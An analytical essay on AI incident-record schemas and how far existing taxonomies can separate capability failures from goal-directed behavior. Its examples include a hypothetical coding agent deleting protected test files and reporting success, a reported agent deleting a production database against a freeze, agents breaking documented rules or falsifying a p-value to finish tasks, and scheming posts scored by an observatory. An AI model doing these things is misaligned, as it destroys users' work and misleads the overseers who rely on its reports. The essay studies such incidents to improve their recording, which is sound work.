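# Designing AI incident records that separate capability failures from goal-directed behavior

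## Capability failures, goal-directed behavior and the cause field

An AI incident database is a collection of records about events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it. The best-known public one, the AI Incident Database, is modeled on the security industry's catalogs of software vulnerabilities. Its editors work mostly from news reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to an MIT AI Incident Tracker count cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database's editors, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it exists to make similar incidents less likely. Preventing a recurrence requires knowing why the incident happened, but public evidence often contains little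 about the cause.

In a constructed example, a developer asks a coding agent (a language model that can read, write and run files on a computer by itself) to repair a billing program and tells it to keep every file in the folder named "tests". Three hours later, the agent reports that the program works and all tests pass, but eleven files are missing from the folder. The developer restores nine from a backup and reports the loss. An editor records in a database that a coding agent deleted files its user had told it to keep, that two files are permanently lost, and that there was no attacker.

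The entry is accurate, but it fits at least three explanations. The agent may have misread the instruction as covering only the top level of the folder, not the subfolder where the eleven files were. It may have read the instruction correctly but lost it, because after three hours of work the opening message had dropped out of the model's context window. Or it may have had the instruction in view throughout but been working towards a test report with no failures rather than a repaired program. If the eleven files held the tests that the program still failed, deleting them was the quickest way to get that report. A clearer instruction would deal with the misreading and a better memory would deal with the forgetting, but neither would do much about an agent that is pursuing a clean report.

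Real records also fail to separate capability failures from goal-directed behavior. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 487 agent-related events, includes a coding agent on the programming platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025. It did so during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The registry classes the agent as semi-autonomous and the data loss as real, but both labels would apply whether the agent forgot the freeze or disregarded it.

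### Incident records and the people who use them

An incident record is one entry in such a database. Its schema is the list of fields in a record, such as date, sector and type of harm, and the values each field may take. A coder is the person or language model that reads the evidence and fills in the fields. A cause field records why the event happened, as opposed to what happened or whom it harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes existing classification systems that sort incidents by the reason for the failure from those that sort them by harm, and treats the two approaches as compatible within one database. For the billing event, a coder could fill in the harm from the developer's complaint alone, but would need evidence about the three hours before the event to fill in the cause.

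Engineers use cause data to decide what to repair. For *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), two researchers independently coded 150 production incidents for root cause and other attributes, and grouped the results into 23 failure modes, such as a slow tool connection that sets off further failures. They included only incidents that already had a documented root cause analysis. Editors of public databases rarely have such analyses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these databases depend on what news outlets report and what companies volunteer.

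People who design safety tests use the same data to find gaps in their tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to find. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no adversary, and no InjecAgent case tests for failures of this kind.

Regulators have also begun to ask for causes. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI providers commits signatories to send the authorities a root cause analysis of serious incidents. In California, one reporting duty under SB 53 depends on something close to a cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers must report loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. They may also have to report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around their controls before anyone is hurt, provided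 that this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer who finds that a model gave a false account of its own actions may therefore have to decide whether that was deception or a bug before knowing whether the law requires a report.

### What the labels mean

A capability failure happens because the system misunderstood, forgot, did not know or could not do something. Goal-directed behavior keeps working toward one outcome and changes its means when blocked, and "goal" here refers to that pattern. Suppose the operating system had refused to delete the eleven files. An agent that had mixed up two folders would have little reason to try another way. An agent working toward a clean test report might empty the files, rename them so that the test software skips them, or change that software's settings.

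*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls a model's behavior consistent with a goal when an observer can view the behavior as performing that task well. The model doesn't have to represent the goal internally or "desire" to pursue it. Under this definition, a coder who enters "goal-directed" is describing a pattern of actions, not the model's inner life, and other people with the same logs can dispute that description.

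A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the intended goal, as passing tests stand in for working code. For most of the three hours, an agent pursuing the proxy would look exactly like one pursuing the goal, since repairing the program also makes tests pass. Their behavior would differ only when they could raise the pass rate without repairing anything.

Misalignment here means a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developer, deployer or user intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any propensity for behavior that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, communities or society. Its example is an early chatbot that sent a user threats nobody had intended. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses it only for a system that knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. An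 agent prone to forgetting instructions could be misaligned under the broad definition but would not be under DeepMind's. If a schema offered "misalignment" as a value without defining it, people could use either definition when filing incidents, and the records would not show which one they used.

Whatever definition is chosen, nobody can observe an intention directly, and almost anything can be called "unintended" after a bad outcome. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, concludes that harmful outcomes alone cannot establish misalignment and that the intention must be fixed before the event. The billing event meets this requirement because the developer wrote the instruction down at the start. If the agent had deleted files that nobody had mentioned, the coder would have to infer what the developer had wanted from their annoyance afterward.

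### Competence and goal are separate questions

Capability failure and goal-directed behavior can occur in the same incident, so a schema should not make them the two values of a single field. The first describes how well the system acted, and the second describes what outcome it acted for. For example, an agent that tries to silence failing tests, but breaks the test software so that every test fails, has pursued an unwanted goal and failed to achieve it. A system can also pursue a wanted goal well, which is the ordinary case and rarely leads anyone to file a record.

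Mixed cases appear even in research that tries to separate the two. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, and distinguishes their "unintended behaviors" from general mistakes. An agent that correctly infers that the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save has made a mistake, whereas an unintended behavior takes coordinated effort towards a harmful outcome. Yet in the paper's leading example, an agent that has to set up one restricted account switches on password logins for the whole machine because it misread that change as part of the task. By the definitions above, the misreading is a capability failure, but the steps that followed were organized and deliberate. If the cause field accepts only one value, the coder has to leave out either the misreading or the deliberate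 steps.

The clearest separation of skill from goal comes from experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but does not pursue the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin, but moving right had produced just as much reward during training. Their formal definition requires that the agent receive little reward in the new conditions and that its path be more probable if it is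 assumed to be maximizing some reward than if it is assumed to be a mechanism optimizing nothing.

Shah and colleagues showed both a capability failure and a goal-directed failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it steered capably around the obstacles to follow that partner and collected repeated penalties. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new conditions. Otherwise they count the failure as one of capability, however purposeful it looks. A coder applying this condition has to ask whether the agent could have repaired the billing program with the eleven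 files in place.

The remedy depends on whether the system was incompetent or had a wrong goal. Making a system more competent usually helps with incompetence, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how it can make matters worse when the goal is wrong, because the system then plans more competently towards that goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that goal and capability misgeneralization are often hard to distinguish in practice. A coder usually has only someone else's description of a single run, and cannot move the coin and run the game again as Langosco and colleagues could.

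*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason not to presume a goal whenever a long run ends badly. The study sampled models at least 30 times on most questions and split their error into bias, where the same wrong result recurs, and variance, where results differ from run to run. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. The models were from 2025, so the balance may have shifted since. Bias doesn't imply a goal either, since an agent that misread the word "tests" the same way every time would make errors that were almost all bias.

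### The assigned goal by forbidden means

The billing event has another possible explanation, which does not fit a two-way split. Suppose the eleven files call an old function that the repair has to remove, so the program will not build while they exist. The agent has the instruction in view, is working on the repair the developer asked for, and deletes the files because it finds no other way to finish. It has misunderstood nothing and is pursuing only the assigned goal, but by forbidden means.

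Researchers now build tasks around this situation. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gives an agent an everyday work assignment that it can complete in full only by touching a protected item, such as a payment that lacks an approval. The agent can either do part of the job, then stop and report, or break the rule and finish. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) also varies the software around the model. On three tasks that a documented rule made impossible, agents from three open-weights models broke the rule in 38.9% of runs, and in 68.8% once the researchers added a layer that makes the agent persist. A commercial model's rate rose from zero to 27.1%. Three tasks are a narrow base for the exact figures, but the assigned goal was the same with and without the added layer, so an investigator who looked only for a hidden objective inside the model would miss a cause that the deployer can switch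 off.

The pattern has also appeared outside benchmarks. Großmann quotes an agent from the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and then continued. The evaluation organization METR called the event a misalignment incident. The quoted line alone fits forbidden means better than an unassigned goal, because the agent's stated reason for continuing was that it could not otherwise complete the task. However, one line from one agent is little evidence about the other agents.

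Whether an incident counts as forbidden means or an unassigned goal depends on how the coder describes the assignment. In a case from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an agent ordered to meet a statistical threshold runs the correct analysis, gets a p-value of 0.018 where it needs one below 0.01, and falsifies the result. If the assignment was to meet the threshold, the agent used forbidden means. If it was to find out whether the data meet the threshold, the agent pursued a proxy goal it was not assigned. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) groups both as cases where the agent nominally fulfills the stated objective but violates a constraint on the way. Separating them requires a rule, and the easiest to check is to treat the outcome named in the written instruction as the assigned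 goal. Under this rule, an agent told to "repair the program" that pursues a clean test report instead has an unassigned goal, while an agent told to "meet the threshold" that falsifies the figure has used forbidden means.

Authorization is a separate question. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs that go wrong without an attacker, labels a step a goal violation whenever the user has not authorized that class of action, as when an agent that should only compare hotels books one. If the user authorized a booking but the agent skipped a required confirmation, the label is procedural. This rule has the advantage that coders can apply it from the request and the action alone. But it would give the deletion of the eleven files the same label under every explanation in the table below.

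| Explanation of the deletion | Outcome the agent served | What became of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | A repaired program | In view, wrongly understood |
| Forgotten instruction | A repaired program | Lost |
| Forbidden means | A repaired program | In view, overridden |
| Unassigned goal | A clean test report | In view, overridden |

### Measuring whether coders agree

A distinction that looks clear in a table is of little use in a database if two coders classify the same evidence differently. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions, examples and procedures reduce this variation but do not eliminate it. Kumar and colleagues had a second person review all 487 of their records, but they report no agreement statistics because that person could see the existing labels.

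The usual statistic is kappa, which corrects the agreement between coders for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two coders each label 100 records, calling 80 capability failures and 20 goal-directed, and they give the same label to 80 records. They would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the records by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is much weaker agreement than the 80% figure suggests. The coders agree least on the rare label. At least one of them called 30 records goal-directed, but both did so for only 10 of those.

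## What existing cause fields can and cannot record

Two coders can agree in their records that an agent was goal-directed only if the schema has a place to record it. The billing event can be used to test existing cause fields. Could a coder record that the agent deleted the eleven files to get a clean test report, and what evidence would the coder have to supply?

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three entries. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, mainly classifies harm. The other two, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) and the taxonomies of the MIT AI Risk Repository, include causes. An older CSET scheme also had a cause field, and its labels are still online. Outside the database, the OECD and Sidhu et al. have each drafted questions about causality for people who report incidents.

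### Technical failure codes

GMF is an attempt to infer technical causes from public incident reports. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) have coders label the system's task, its underlying technology and the technical failures that contributed to the harm. Coders mark each label as "known" (almost certain) or "potential" (probable), attach the passages of the report that support it, and can explain their reasoning in free text.

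These supporting passages make GMF labels unusually easy to check. For the billing event, the passages would have to come from the developer's complaint, which describes missing files and an agent that claimed success. A reader who checked a label such as "wrong objective" against them would see that they support a misreading equally well.

Pittaras and McGregor first tried the scheme on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Coders entered an average of 3.78 failure causes per incident, and 51% of all labels were only "potential". That figure includes labels for tasks and technologies, and since the task is nearly always known, the share of "potential" labels among failure causes was probably higher.

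The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page gives more recent counts. The most used "known" failure is generalization failure (68 incidents), followed by unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), distributional bias (39) and misinformation generation hazard (36). The most used "potential" failure is limited dataset (26). None of the five most used codes in either field refers to a wrong objective. A rarer code might, and coders can add one, because Pittaras and McGregor left the set open so that it could change as safety researchers' opinions did.

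The most commonly used code also blurs the distinction between capability failures and goal-directed behavior. A coder could fairly apply it both to Langosco and colleagues' agent, which kept its skill but ignored the moved coin, and to an agent that lost its skill in new conditions.

GMF has a field for goals, which the database defines as goals that the system almost certainly or probably pursued. In practice, coders fill it with assigned tasks, such as autonomous driving (37 incidents) and face recognition (24), and the coding procedure relies on this. The coder reads the task from the report, looks up earlier incidents with the same task, and combines them with expert knowledge to infer first the technology and then the failure. For the billing event, the coder would enter "code generation" and look up other coding incidents, although "a clean test report" seems to fit the field's definition.

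The failure code would therefore rest partly on earlier coders' entries about other systems. This is reasonable for a common fault such as biased training data. But if earlier coders had attributed most deletions to forgetting, the next coder would have a reason to do the same without new evidence about the agent involved.

GMF accepts several failures per incident, so it can record mixed cases, such as an agent that misreads its task and then methodically pursues the wrong one. However, it cannot mark two causes as alternatives. Every label stands for a failure that contributed, or probably contributed, to the incident. A coder who thinks the agent either misread the instruction or overrode it can only list both as "potential", and readers may take them for joint causes.

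### Fields that refer to intention

The older CSET scheme came closer to recording misalignment. Its causative-factors field had four values. Two CSET annotators independently classified every incident and colleagues reviewed the labels, but CSET warns readers to expect mistakes. The definitions and counts below come from the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page.

| Value | When it applies | Incidents |
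|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behavior did not match the true intentions of its designer, operator or others | 45 |
| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs, or changes in them | 35 |
| Assurance | People could not adequately monitor or control the system during operation | 16 |
| Unknown or unclear | The annotators could not tell | 22 |

The scheme covered 100 incidents and the counts add up to 118, so some incidents have more than one value.

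"Specification" is almost a definition of misalignment, but it compares people's intentions with the system's behavior rather than with what the system was pursuing. An agent that misreads an instruction and one that overrides it both act against the user's intentions. All four explanations of the deletion would count as specification failures, so the 45 incidents can't be used to estimate how often systems pursue the wrong outcome. Großmann's objection also applies to the reference to "true" intentions wherever nobody wrote the intention down before the event.

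The other values overlap with "specification" too. If the opening instruction had dropped out of the context window, a coder could attribute the failure to the session's length and add "robustness". If the developer could not have stopped the agent during the three hours, "assurance" would also apply. An engineer would learn little from the three labels about whether to fix the agent's memory or its objective.

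CSETv0 also had a field for the probable level of intent, with 72 incidents labeled as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as deliberate or expected. Annotators judged intent from the viewpoint of the people responsible for the system. They labeled an incident an accident if it was established or highly likely that the harm came from the system acting unexpectedly, and unclear if the evidence was contradictory or too thin. This rule is workable, but if the people responsible didn't expect the behavior, harm from an agent that deliberately pursued a clean test report would be labeled an accident, just as harm from a forgetful agent would.

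The intent field in the MIT taxonomies is harder to interpret. *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) introduced these taxonomies to classify risks collected from earlier publications, because the existing classifications were too different to combine. The causal taxonomy records which entity caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy records the kind of risk. Both describe how a publication presents a risk, but coders have since applied them to past events.

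The definition of "intentional" is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but it does not specify whose goal. Suppose the billing agent deleted the files because it expected the deletion to produce a clean report. The loss of the tests was then an expected outcome for the agent but not for the developer. The definition's example, an AI that someone intentionally programmed to deceive, suggests that the intentions are human, yet the entity field allows the AI itself to be the cause.

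The combination of "AI" and "intentional" appears to be a poor stand-in for goal-directed behavior, judging by the counts on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page. Of 988 classified incidents, 699 have AI as the entity, 281 have humans and 8 have something else. On intent, 416 are intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 neither. Even if all 289 incidents without AI as the entity were intentional, 127 incidents would still combine "AI" with "intentional". According to the domain counts, at most eight incidents in the whole set can carry the label for an AI pursuing its own goals, so at least 119 of the 127 must be about something else.

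### Own goals and lack of capability as alternatives

The MIT domain taxonomy is the only one of these schemes with separate categories for capability failures and goal-directed behavior. Its seventh domain, for system safety, failures and limitations, contains subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", and subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness". A coder could enter 7.1 if they believed the billing agent was working toward a clean test report, or 7.3 if they believed it had forgotten the instruction.

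The definitions of subdomains 7.1 and 7.3 are less distinct than their titles. Subdomain 7.1 covers systems that act in conflict with ethical standards or human goals, especially those of designers and users. It mentions goal misgeneralization and reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task, as possible origins. But a forgetful agent also acts in conflict with its user's goals. Subdomain 7.3 covers systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions, which also fairly describes the agent that ignored the moved coin. An agent that pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means is hard to classify, because the title of 7.1 seems to exclude it (the goal is not the agent's own) while the definition seems to include it.

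The AI Incident Database's page lists 261 incidents in Domain 7, and 253 of them are in subdomain 7.3. Subdomain 7.1 has at most eight, because the remainder also includes any incidents classified under dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, or AI welfare. These counts are weak evidence that goal-directed incidents are rare, because most failures look like poor performance in a news report, and a coder who must choose one subdomain has little reason to pick the more demanding explanation.

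A language model assigned these labels. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses the same approach and covers 1,600 incidents, according to its main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes the procedure. The model summarizes the reports and assigns the domain, subdomain and causal labels in one call, then rates the severity of each harm in another. It works from the same news reports and public submissions as a human editor, so it has no more evidence of what happened inside the agent.

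The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker currently ranks malicious actors first among its domains and system failures second, and classifies about half of all incidents as intentional. In an earlier version, malicious actors accounted for 35% and system failures for 22%, and the Initiative noted that the overwhelming majority of the system failures were in subdomain 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness).

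The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. This decline does not by itself show a shift from incompetent systems to misaligned ones. The share of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year over the same period, which could reduce the share of capability failures even if their number stayed the same.

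The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of how reliable the tracker's labels are. Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents from the raw reports, then resolved their disagreements. The researchers compared this consensus with the labels from eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. On the causal taxonomy, every model agreed with the consensus clearly more often than the reviewers had initially agreed with each other. On subdomains, some models fell short of the reviewers' initial agreement by about one incident.

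These results are encouraging for sorting news reports at scale, but they hardly test the choice between 7.1 and 7.3. The researchers chose one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common, so only two of the ten came from domain 7. The reviewers also had to ignore anything they knew from outside the reports, so a model that matches them has read the reports as an expert would but has not necessarily found the cause.

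The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025) introduced a diagram of potential causes for each incident, along with entries for ambiguities and alternative interpretations. For the billing event, the model could use these entries to list the misreading as an alternative to a goal of the agent's own. But users can't count these alternatives the way they count subdomains, because the tracker still assigns one category per taxonomy. The June 2026 update raises the possibility of scoring the relevance of every category instead. That would help with incidents that belong to two categories at once, but relevance is not the same as probability, because 7.1 and 7.3 could both be highly relevant to an incident whose cause is unknown.

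### Causality questions on reporting forms

Reporting forms collect information earlier, from people who may have seen the event or run the system. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for the OECD. Seven are mandatory, including how the AI system relates to the incident. Reporters can choose one or more of six relationships and add an explanation. Three concern what the system did: it caused the incident directly, played a secondary part in it, or missed a problem it should have handled. The other three cover people who misused the system or trusted it too much, mistakes by developers, operators or users, and systems that worked as intended but broke the law.

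A goal-directed agent has no obvious place among these options. Perset and colleagues define a direct cause as a malfunction or an erroneous output, such as when a self-driving car misinterprets road signals and crashes. An agent that deletes failing tests to get a clean report may be achieving its goal without malfunctioning. A reporter could stretch "direct cause" to cover this case or describe it under "other", and two reporters with the same suspicion might well choose differently.

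The optional criteria are more flexible. Reporters can tick a box if the incident is linked to the training data, the model, the interaction of several AI systems or an unintended use, and explain the link in a short answer. For example, a reporter could tick the box for the model and write "Deleted the tests that it could not pass." But if the explanation is only free text, someone has to read every answer to count such cases. The form also has no field for how sure the reporter is.

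Another optional criterion covers the steps to reproduce the incident. It gets little attention in the framework but could be more useful than any of the cause boxes. If the developer supplied the original program, the instruction and the agent's version, someone else could repeat the session and see whether the deletion recurs. Perset and colleagues do not claim that their framework settles causes. They expect policymakers may want separate guidelines for obtaining such information from people with privileged access.

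Sidhu and colleagues separate the event from its explanation more strictly. In their template, they tell reporters to describe observable behavior and to "avoid causal explanations". For the billing event, a reporter would write "the agent deleted eleven files and reported that all tests passed" rather than "the agent cheated". If an investigator later finds that the agent forgot the instruction, only the explanation has to change.

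Reporters give the explanation in a later part of the form, where they must describe suspected contributing factors and tick at least one of nine boxes. These cover data, model, system, deployment context, user behavior, organizational context, governance or policy gaps, external factors and "unknown". "Model issue" is the only box specifically about the model, and it would cover both a misreading and a goal nobody assigned. The boxes work better for causes outside the model. If the deployer had added a layer that makes the agent persist, like the one in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, a reporter could tick "system issue" or "deployment context" and direct the investigator to something the deployer can change.

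Sidhu and colleagues want initial reports to show uncertainty, and they require reporters to mark dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. The boxes for contributing factors have no such marking. A reporter can tick "unknown", but one who ticks "model issue" as a guess can say so only in the text. This matters because a cause is usually harder to establish than a date.

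Their template allows initial, follow-up and final reports on the same incident, so a reporter can correct an early guess. In the European Commission's templates for serious incidents, reporters likewise give a likely cause first and the definitive root cause in the final report.

### A different meaning of "misalignment"

Adding the word "misalignment" to one of these fields would not by itself solve the problem, because researchers use it for very different things. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system misaligned when it performs a task with different traits from the ones workers would have preferred. Its data come from the AI Incident Database, so someone looking for research on misalignment in that database's incidents could easily find this study and assume its figures measure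 a different kind of misalignment.

The researchers started with 1,256 incidents and used GPT-5 to find 286 that happened at work. In 214 of those, they identified 482 occurrences of particular work tasks, such as gathering legal research. In a survey, 202 workers rated how AI should perform tasks they knew well on twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as practical or imaginative. GPT-5 judged from news coverage which traits the system had shown in each incident, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait. An occurrence counted as misaligned if workers preferred the opposite trait and GPT-5 judged that the incident would not have happened with that trait. Of the 482 occurrences, 378 met both conditions, across 179 incidents.

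Most of these cases need not involve a system pursuing an outcome that nobody assigned. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of the misaligned occurrences, was a basic system where workers wanted a precise one. In one case, a South African legal team used an AI research tool that invented case law for an urgent court filing. The study classes the tool as too imaginative for lawyers who needed something practical. Under the definitions used for the billing event, inventing a judgment because the system lacks a real one is a capability failure. Classifying it as goal-directed would require further evidence, such as the tool repeatedly finding new ways to get fabricated cases past a citation check.

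The traits themselves also help explain the high total. Asking whether a false citation would have appeared if the tool had been precise is nearly circular, because the false citation is itself a lack of precision. Almost any capability failure would therefore pass that test.

Two researchers reviewed GPT-5's trait labels on 100 randomly selected incidents. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.87 between the researchers and 0.90 between their agreed labels and the model's. The researchers could already see the model's labels when they made their judgments, which tends to raise agreement. Even a perfect kappa would show only that people can consistently apply this definition of misalignment as a mismatch of traits.

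The counterfactual question would be useful in a cause field if it used a more specific alternative than "precise". A coder could ask whether the billing agent would still have deleted the files if the instruction had been restored to its context window, or if all the tests had already been passing. A "no" to the first question would suggest that the agent forgot the instruction, and a "no" to the second would suggest that it deleted the files to get a clean report. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues had a model answer their version of the question from news articles, but someone with access to the program and the billing agent could test both changes directly.

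## The Loss of Control Observatory's 0–9 scale

A developer who cannot rerun the billing agent may still have a screenshot of the session. The Loss of Control Observatory collects such evidence from posts on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) explain how they built the prototype and describe the 698 incidents they found between October 2025 and March 2026. A language model codes each post and must judge whether a mundane error explains the behavior at least as well as scheming does. The GMF, CSET and MIT schemes don't require that comparison.

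The Observatory defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which requires both concealment and misalignment. The 698 incidents only have to be "scheming-related", a wider category that also includes misalignment without concealment, concealment without misalignment, and anything else that might be a precursor to scheming or help researchers understand it.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

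The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, included either a term related to scheming or an expression of alarm, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. They built the scheming terms from 175 base words and phrases. Some of these imply a purpose ("power-seeking", "own agenda"), but people use others ("glitch", "malfunction", "hallucinate") to describe ordinary failures. The search therefore also found posts by users who did not suspect a hidden goal.

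The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, passed 183,420 of them (about 5.4%). A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text and images of each remaining post and scored it from 0 to 9. Of the posts it read, 895 real-world posts (about 0.5%) scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

Merging posts is hard because several users can have the same accident with the same product. The researchers grouped posts first by similar wording, then by product and type of action within a 60-day window, and then reviewed every group of three or more posts. They call this review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it. The review correctly separated six posts about Claude deleting data, each describing a different user's loss.

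Five posts about Replit's agent became five incidents, which seems too many. According to the paper, two report the deletion of a production database, two report the wiping of a codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of destructive actions by several agents. The database deletion also looks like the one that Kumar and colleagues date to July 2025, three months before the collection period began. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698. But the scoring model doesn't record when an event happened, so the monthly counts are based on the dates of posts and can include an old event as a new one.

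Screenshots also limit what a coder can learn. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to shared chats more reliable, because users can't doctor them and they show much longer exchanges. But agents that work on a user's files often run outside a chat window, so their sessions tend to reach X as screenshots. One screenshot from the billing agent's three hours might show the deletion and the final report, but probably not whether the opening instruction was still in the context window. Without that information, a coder can't tell whether the agent forgot the instruction or overrode it.

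### What each score requires

The researchers wrote a description of each score and treat posts that score 5 or more as credible. The table condenses their descriptions. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around a model's safeguards.

| Score | What the post has to show | Unique incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, such as a joke, an advertisement or a hypothetical | Not counted |
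| 1 | Unexpected behavior that is clearly a mundane error, a jailbreak or the user's own doing | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim of scheming-related behavior without a transcript, screenshot or link | Not counted |
| 3 | Some evidence, but other explanations are at least as plausible | Not counted |
| 4 | Unusual behavior with supporting evidence, but the evidence is incomplete, the context unclear or an innocent explanation still plausible | Not counted |
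| 5 | Clear evidence of apparent misalignment, covertness or both, with mundane explanations less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behavior minor or the credibility in some doubt | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behavior that is limited in scope or severity, such as a single action | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of strategic misalignment over several steps, or of notable concealment, that is clearly not an error | 29 |
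| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous, verifiable evidence of serious behavior that is clearly strategic and clearly covert | 0 |

If the developer posts about the eleven missing files without an image, the post gets a 2. A screenshot of the empty folder might raise it only to 3, because a misreading would explain an empty folder just as well. If the screenshot shows the instruction and the agent's delete command, a coder could defend a 4 or a 5. If it also shows the agent writing that the tests in those files still fail and that removing them will produce a clean report, a 6 or 7 would fit. The agent did the same thing in every version, and the score rises only because the developer captured more of it, as it should in a measure of evidence.

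Above 6, however, the score depends mostly on how serious the behavior was, not on how strong the evidence is. If an agent deletes one file against instructions, and a complete log proves that it had the instruction in view, a post about the incident would still normally score no higher than 6, because a 7 requires several strategic steps or notable concealment. The only 8 went to an agent that published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. At the low end of the scale, a claim with no evidence gets a 2, which is higher than the 1 given to a well-documented mundane error.

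So the score combines how good the evidence is, whether scheming explains it better than an error does, and how serious the behavior was. Combining them matters most at 5, the score given to 516 of the 698 incidents (74%). An incident can get a 5 because the screenshot shows only part of something serious, because a complete transcript shows something trivial, or because the coder had doubts about the post. An investigator would want more of the log in the first case, could leave the second alone, and would contact the user in the third.

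Shaffer Shane and colleagues intended the scores as a relative signal of which posts to investigate first. A single number is reasonable for that purpose, because an analyst with 183,420 posts should start with serious events that have good evidence. Using the same number to decide what counts as an incident is a problem, because people who see only the total cannot recover the three judgments behind it.

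The instructions also conflict in places. A mundane error scores 1 and an unsupported claim scores 2 under the level descriptions, but both score 0 under other parts of the prompt. The conflict shouldn't change the count, since all these scores are below 5, but two careful coders could score the same case differently.

### The default to mundane error

The prompt's last rule is to choose mundane error when in doubt between that and scheming. A related rule is to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain. For scores of 7 and above, the model must also consider whether a skeptical safety researcher who saw only the post would find the incident genuine and noteworthy. The researchers added guidance like this after early versions of the prompt produced inflated scores.

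People who post about an AI on X are often alarmed, and the search terms select for alarm, so it makes sense for the default to put the burden of proof on the more dramatic explanation. But this gives doubt and error the same code. The coder enters mundane error if the evidence shows that the billing agent forgot the instruction, and also if the evidence fits forgetting and overriding equally well, so the database doesn't record which cases were uncertain.

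Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest in the paper that future monitors track whether a growing share of incidents looks strategic rather than merely erroneous. That would be hard to do with the observatory's data, because calculating the share requires a count of errors, and the scale groups known errors with unresolved cases, jokes and advertisements below 5.

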